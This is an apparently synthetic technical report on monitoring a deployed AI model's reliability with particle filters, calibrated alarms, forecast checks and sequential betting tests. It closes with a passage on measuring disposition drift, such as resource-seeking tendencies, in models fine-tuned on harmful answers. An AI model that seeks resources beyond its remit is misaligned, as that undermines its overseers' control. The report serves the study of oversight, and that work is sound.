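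An operator can easily detect a grader update by storing a few hundred answers that people have checked and running the grader on them every week. The answers are fixed, so if the verdicts change by more than the grader's usual inconsistency, the grader has changed. The operator can also run the new grader on last month's answers, which puts both months on the same scale without new calls to the deployed model.

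The study of AI-generated web pages shows how to jointly estimate a changing rate and the errors of the tools used to measure it. Visokay and colleagues used software that detects AI-generated text but sometimes flags human writing and misses AI writing. Pages from before 2022 should contain almost no AI-generated text, so they used flags on those pages to estimate the false positive rate. They used labelled test sets to estimate sensitivity. Their model allows the error rates to vary between kinds of page and to shift after 2022, and it includes the uncertainty about those rates in the final intervals. A set of deliberately wrong answers could similarly be used to estimate how often a grader marks wrong answers as correct.

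Two of their precautions apply directly to language-model graders. They did not count a commercial detector as independent evidence, because its errors were too closely correlated with those of an open detector they already used. Two graders from the same model family may also make the same errors. They also estimated errors separately for different kinds of page, which matters when the mix of pages or tasks changes. Suppose the deployed model's reliability is 0.80 for both English and non-English tasks. The grader's specificity is 0.90 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for English and 0.85 for the rest. A shift from 80% English tasks to 50% would lower the recorded success rate from 76.4% to 74%.

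In BenchDrift, Thakur and colleagues kept the same model for writing rewordings but replaced the models that checked and graded them. The share of problems on which rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell from 45.9% to 36.2%, but the ranking of models by fragility barely changed. Comparisons between models under one grader may therefore be safer to rely on than the absolute rates.

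### Telling the causes apart

An operator with anchors, group labels and stored answers can distinguish the main causes of a fall in the overall pass rate. The table applies when one grader marks both the anchors and the live tasks.

| Cause | Pass rate on anchors | Pass rate within each group | Verdicts on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Mix shift | Same | Same | Same |
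| Harder tasks from users | Same | Falls | Same |
| Stricter grader | Falls | Falls | Change |

Two causes can occur together, for example when a provider updates the deployed model and the grader on the same day. Suppose the recorded rate on anchors falls from 78% to 69%, and the stored answers show that the grader's sensitivity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90 while its specificity has risen from 0.90 to 0.95. The new grader would have recorded 73% for an unchanged model, so it accounts for five of the nine percentage points. Solving the equation for $r$ with the new error rates gives a true reliability of about 75% on the anchors, down from 80%.

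## Setting an alarm and checking the filter

A filter gives a new distribution for reliability every evening, and the operator needs a rule for when to act on it. The first step is to choose an acceptable region, the set of reliabilities that call for no action, such as 75% and above. The weights of the particles inside that region $A$ add up to the probability that the deployed model is currently acceptable:

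$$P(r_t \in A \mid y_{1:t}) \approx \sum_{i:\; r_t^{(i)} \in A} w_t^{(i)}.$$

The alarm is on whenever this total is below a threshold δ and off otherwise. If the operator tracks several groups, the region can set a minimum for each, such as 85% for developers and 55% for accountants. A particle then counts only if it meets both conditions.

Ross distinguishes the region from the threshold. The region describes what the service needs, while the threshold determines how much doubt the operator will tolerate before acting. If a false alarm costs $c_0$ and a missed fault costs $c_1$, a calculation for a single day gives

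$$\delta = \frac{c_1}{c_0 + c_1}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a missed fault and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 0.8 if the missed fault is four times as harmful. But monitoring continues daily, and this formula ignores the harm caused by delay and the option of waiting for the next day's results.

### Thresholds and false alarms

With a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate depends on how far the model's usual reliability is above the bottom of the acceptable region. One example is the settled filter with 50 tasks a day and a drift rate of 0.1, tracking a model whose reliability stays at exactly 80%. By a normal approximation, the alarm is on for about 18% of days if the acceptable region starts at 78%, 1.5% if it starts at 75%, and almost never if it starts at 70%.

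The operator can calibrate the threshold to a chosen false-alarm rate using simulated streams from a model that has not degraded. Ross's procedure, applied to daily counts, is as follows.

1. Take outcomes from a period when the model was working acceptably, and draw a reliability from the distribution they support.
2. Simulate 200 days of counts at that reliability.
3. Run the filter once over the simulated counts and store its daily probability of acceptable operation.
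4. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
5. For each candidate threshold, count how often the alarm would have switched on, and choose the threshold with an average closest to the target, such as one false alarm in 200 days.

Drawing a new reliability each time accounts for the operator's uncertainty about the normal level. If the normal level is known to be 80%, the same normal approximation gives a threshold of about 0.42 for this target, using the 50-task filter and a limit of 75%.

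Calibrated thresholds vary widely. Ross's three main examples, which track failure times, defect rates and wine measurements, needed thresholds of 0.485, about 0.99 and 0.205 respectively. In the wine example, Ross also minimised the number of days spent in false alarm, because counting only how often the alarm switches on would favour a threshold so high that the alarm comes on once and stays on.

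The amount of reference data also affects how quickly the filter detects a fault. In the failure-time study, Ross gave the filter an inaccurate prior for the normal rate. It detected the first fault after an average of 7.2 observations when it had 50 reference observations, and after 17.2 when it had only five.

The accuracy of the calibration depends on how closely the simulated streams match real ones. If outcomes are clustered so that daily counts have 1.8 times the binomial variance, the threshold of 0.42 gives a false alarm about every 50 days instead of every 200. If real outcomes are clustered, the operator should simulate clustered outcomes too.

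A model update also makes the old calibration unreliable. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows this with a question-answering system that produces sets of candidate answers, which are meant to leave out the right answer at most 10% of the time. When a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate rose to 16.4% with calibration on the old model's scores, but was 9.9% with fresh calibration.

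### A drifting defect rate

Ross tested the alarm on simulated batches of 500 items and counted a defect rate of up to 2% as acceptable. The true rate stayed at 1% for 50 batches, climbed steadily to 4% over the next 60, held there for 40 and fell back to 1% over the last 50. It first exceeded the 2% limit at batch 71 and fell back below it at batch 184. The filter assumed a random walk on the logit scale with a drift rate of 0.08, and it started from a reference sample of 50 normal batches.

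| | 1,000 particles | 5,000 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| False alarms per 200 normal batches (target 1) | 1.24 | 0.79 |
| Mean delay after the rate became unacceptable | 0.01 batches | 0.03 batches |
| Mean delay in recognising recovery | 12.7 batches | 12.1 batches |
| Runs that missed the recovery | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Alarms that began before batch 71, per run | 1.66 | 1.59 |

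The filter never missed the fault. The near-zero delay means the alarm was almost always on at batch 71, partly because the threshold of 0.985 is very high. With that threshold, the alarm comes on as soon as the probability of unacceptable operation exceeds 1.5%. Some of the early alarms were useful warnings, because the rate had been climbing since batch 50 and had nearly doubled by batch 70.

The high threshold also explains the slow recovery, since the alarm stays on until the filter's estimated probability that the rate is acceptable reaches 98.5%. The true delay is probably longer than 12 batches, because the simulation ended only 16 batches after the recovery and the average leaves out runs in which the alarm was still on at the end.

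Ross then applied two lower thresholds to the same 5,000-particle runs.

| Threshold | Mean delay in detecting the fault | Early alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.03 batches | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.93 batches | 0.258 |
| 0.1 | 8.97 batches | 0.006 |

A threshold of 0.1 nearly eliminates early alarms, and the defect rate has reached only about 2.5% when the alarm triggers. Waiting does little harm when the rate climbs this slowly, but a sudden fault would do more damage in nine batches.

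These results apply roughly to AI monitoring, because 500 items at a 2% defect rate are about as informative on the logit scale as 50 tasks at 80% reliability. The same logit change would take a model from 80% to about 49% reliability in 60 days, and the limit would be 66%. Most gradual declines would be slower and harder to detect.

### A fault in the unexpected direction

Calibration controls false alarms, but it cannot show which faults the monitor will miss. For example, Ross's failure-time filter missed most first episodes in which the failure rate fell, because its prior was set for a rise. A rise of the size it was set for would have shortened the average wait between failures from 0.1 to 0.025, but the actual change lengthened it to 0.2, so the long waits counted as evidence against that kind of fault.

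When the filter did detect the first episode, it took 37 observations on average. The simple random walk for reliability is equally likely to move up or down, but a jump model that allows only declines would have the same trouble detecting improvements. Before relying on an alarm, the operator should also simulate faults of several sizes in both directions.

### Checking each day's forecast

The alarm assumes that the state-space model is right, and the operator can test this by comparing each count with the filter's forecast. After the overnight step, each particle implies a binomial distribution for the day's count. The weighted average of these is the forecast, and $F_t(y)$ is its probability of $y$ passes or fewer. The position of the actual count within the forecast is

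$$u_t = F_t(y_t - 1) + v_t\,[F_t(y_t) - F_t(y_t - 1)],$$

where $v_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is a randomised version of the probability integral transform. The random number is necessary because, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out, the plain version is not uniform for whole-number outcomes even when the forecasts are ideal.

For the settled filter at 80%, a day with 35 passes gives a $u_t$ between about 0.05 and 0.09. If the model is right, the $u_t$ values are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent from day to day, as *Theory and Inference for a Class of Observation-driven Models* (2012) states for time series of counts. Over 100 days, each bar of a ten-bar histogram should contain about ten values.

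In *On the performance of particle filters with adaptive number of particles*, Elvira, Miguez and Djurić (2019) use a simulated version of this check. They draw fictitious observations from the forecast and record where the real one ranks among them. They then test the ranks for uniformity or for correlation over time, and use the result to adjust the number of particles. The effective sample size (ESS) cannot guide this adjustment once a filter has lost track of the state.

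When a filter tracks one pass rate with thousands of particles, a failed check more often means that the filter's assumed model is wrong than that it has too few particles. *Forecasting observables with particle filters* (Leung, Forbes and colleagues, 2019) compared several filters on simulated data and on daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index. The filters differed in efficiency but forecast almost equally well, even when the assumed model was wrong. Changing the filter is therefore unlikely to fix bad forecasts unless the old filter had failed outright.

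### What the forecast errors reveal

The first thing to check is the shape of the histogram. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) summarises the standard patterns. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a triangle means they are biased in one direction. The correlation between successive days' errors helps separate causes that produce the same shape. The figures below assume a true drift rate of 0.1, 50 tasks a day and reliability near 80%, and come from a normal approximation.

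| Problem | Typical error compared with forecast | Correlation between successive days |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate too small (0.03) | 20% larger | +0.28 |
| Drift rate too large (0.3) | 19% smaller | −0.23 |
| Clustered outcomes (1.8 times the binomial variance) | 30% larger | −0.05 |

If the drift rate is too small, the filter lags behind reliability and errs in the same direction for days. If it is too large, the filter overreacts to each count and then has to correct itself. Clusters that last only a day widen the errors without correlating them from one day to the next. A fixed panel of tasks with very different difficulties narrows the errors and produces a hump. *Randomized Predictive P-values* (2017) reports that this kind of check has high power to detect excess variance in simulated counts.

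An operator could easily mistake clustering for fast drift. Raising the drift rate from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the forecast widths nearly right for clustered outcomes, but it also changes the correlation to about −0.25, so it is worth checking both the widths and the correlation.

A missed jump produces a run of errors in the same direction. If reliability falls from 80% to 65% and the filter has a drift rate of 0.05, a typical $u_t$ is about 0.01 on the first day and only about 0.2 a week later. A histogram of a year's values would hardly show such a run, so the operator should plot the values in date order.

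Longer memory leaves correlations between errors that refitting the drift rate does not remove. Momentum makes errors tend to have the same sign for several days, and a weekly cycle in user traffic makes errors seven days apart similar. If rollbacks restore earlier levels, large errors will follow releases, and the filter will repeatedly have to re-estimate a level it has already tracked. These patterns take time to detect because, with 100 days of data, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.1.

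A weaker model, harder tasks and a stricter grader can all produce the same pass counts, and therefore the same forecast errors. Returning users with persistent habits can look like slow drift in the model. Even a filter that predicts tomorrow's pass count accurately may attribute today's fall to the wrong cause. Telling these causes apart takes additional data, such as anchor tasks and stored answers.

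### Comparing models by their forecasts

Forecast checks can show that a model is inadequate, but not which alternative is better. To compare alternatives, the operator can run each one over the same days and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual counts. A model scores badly on ordinary days if its forecasts are too wide, and on surprising days if they are too narrow.

If the true drift rate is 0.1, a filter set to 0.03 or 0.3 loses about 0.1 a day on this scale. After 30 days, the correct rate would typically be ahead by a factor of 20 to 30. The comparison is fair only if the operator did not fit any of the candidates to the days being scored.

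Whether to include rare jumps is harder to judge. In the earlier example of a fall from 80% to 65%, the filter put the probability of a jump at 67% after five days, which implies that the data were only about three times as probable under the jump model as under the small-step model. With a daily jump probability of 1%, 110 days without a jump could erase that advantage. A record with one update is therefore weak evidence on whether to include jumps, and the evidence on how often providers change their models is a better guide.

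Also, all the candidates may be poor, so the one with the best score should still have to pass the checks for uniformity and independence.

### Tests with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Repeating any of these checks every evening increases the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to independent daily results, would give about 18 false alarms a year. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common industry method that monitors a language-model grader by repeating a z-test on a rolling window. The method gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

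Sequential tests avoid the problem by bounding the chance of ever giving a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor α-valid if that chance is at most α under every process consistent with the stated model.

One way to build such a test is by betting. Let the null hypothesis be that each task passes with probability at least 75%, whatever has happened before. A bettor starts with one unit of capital, multiplies it by 1.4 after every failure and by 0.867 after every pass. At a pass probability of exactly 75%, the average multiplier is

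$$0.25 \times 1.4 + 0.75 \times 0.867 = 1,$$

and at any higher probability it is below 1. By Ville's inequality, capital that cannot grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check it after every task and give an alarm at 20. This requires no drift rate and no assumption about how reliability moves.

If the true pass rate is 65% from the start, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.025 per task, and the alarm comes after two or three days on average. But if the model first spends months at 80%, the bettor loses almost everything and cannot recover in time. Farran solves this by reserving part of the capital for every possible starting date. The capital then follows

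$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the day's combined multiplier. Another solution is to start a new test every day. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, cite a classical result that if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

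The table compares these tests with the filter for a fall from 80% to 65% and a limit of 75%. All delays are approximate.

| Monitor | Assurance about false alarms | Days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a threshold of 0.42 | About one in 200 days if the simulated streams are realistic | 2 |
| New betting test every day | At least 200 days to a false alarm on average | 4 to 5 |
| Betting over all start dates, after 30 good days | At most a 5% chance ever | 8 |
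| Betting over all start dates, after a year of good days | At most a 5% chance ever | 12 |

The betting figures are favourable because the multipliers suit a fall to exactly 65%. If reliability fell to 72%, the capital would typically shrink over time, even though 72% is below the limit. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes the same weakness, where evidence stops building up when a system drifts in an unexpected way. Bets that adapt to past outcomes reduce this problem.

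The guarantee also may not hold if failures come in clusters. One failure then makes the next more likely, so the pass probability can fall below 75% within a cluster even when the daily average is acceptable. Betting once a day on the share of tasks passed avoids this problem, but takes about nine days instead of two or three to detect a model that passes only 65% of tasks from the start.

### What the tests have detected

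Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method allows the data to drift and requires only independent observations and a bounded loss. On handwritten digits with three kinds of distortion, only shifting the images consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, and the method raised no alarm for changes that did not hurt performance.

When the data drift, however, the method tests the average error since monitoring began. If a model's pass rate is 80% for 100 days and then drops to 65%, the average stays above 75% for another 50 days. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests an average over all time so far. An operator who wants to track current reliability would need to restart such tests regularly.

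Farran's monitor tests whether the distribution of forecast positions changes, so it could run directly on the filter's $u_t$ values. In 10,000 simulated streams, it gave a false alarm on 3.8% and detected an abrupt change in all the others, after 77 observations on average. ADWIN, a widely used detector with no lifetime guarantee, took 27 and had fewer false alarms in that test. At one value a day, 77 observations would take 11 weeks. A reliability filter usually adapts to a jump well before then, and its forecast errors would return to normal, leaving the monitor no change to detect. Farran's monitor is therefore better suited to finding lasting faults in the filter than single jumps in reliability. It also assumes that values before the change are independent, and it can give an alarm when forecasts improve.

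Other studies have applied sequential tests to language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) detected changes in toxicity and translation performance with hundreds of prompts, using an adjustable tolerance for small changes. To tell a changed grader from a changed product, Li added a second test in which the current grader repeatedly re-scores stored answers that people have labelled. The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs with a silent change of grader version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt. If the main monitor reacts to a grader change before the stored answers reveal it, the operator may blame the product.

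*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitors of clinical prediction models should have explicit error rates. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

A sequential test controls false alarms without a transition model, but it does not estimate how reliable the model is now or when it has recovered. A filter estimates both, but its probabilities depend on its assumptions. An operator can use the filter for daily decisions and a sequential test as a slower check that does not share the filter's assumptions about drift.

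### How much drift could remain hidden

When no alarm sounds, the operator still needs to know how large a change the monitor could have missed. Kaplan's instrument for detecting disposition drift (changes in a model's tendencies, such as seeking extra resources) reports this. Its two main question sets each contain 30 questions in six wordings. Every version of a model answers every question twice, which shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. On the resource-seeking questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

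Kaplan calculates the minimum detectable drift and an equivalence bound. The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time, and equals 2.8 standard errors. Halving this drift takes four times as many questions. The equivalence bound applies after a test detects no change, and is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the change.

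| Resource-seeking comparison | Measured change in points | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful training answers against none | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful training answers against none | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |

Neither test detected a change, but only the first rules out a shift of five points. That result does not account for differences of up to about three points between servers. It also applies only with reasoning on, since the same model's aligned answers fell by 30 points when reasoning was off.

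Better grading would not have tightened these bounds much. The automatic grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons that Kaplan analysed, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

The same calculation works for a reliability filter. With 50 graded tasks a day and reliability near 80%, each settled estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If two estimates at least a month apart are identical, the 90% interval for the change between them extends about 6.5 points either side of zero. Grading about 125 tasks a day would reduce that margin to five points.
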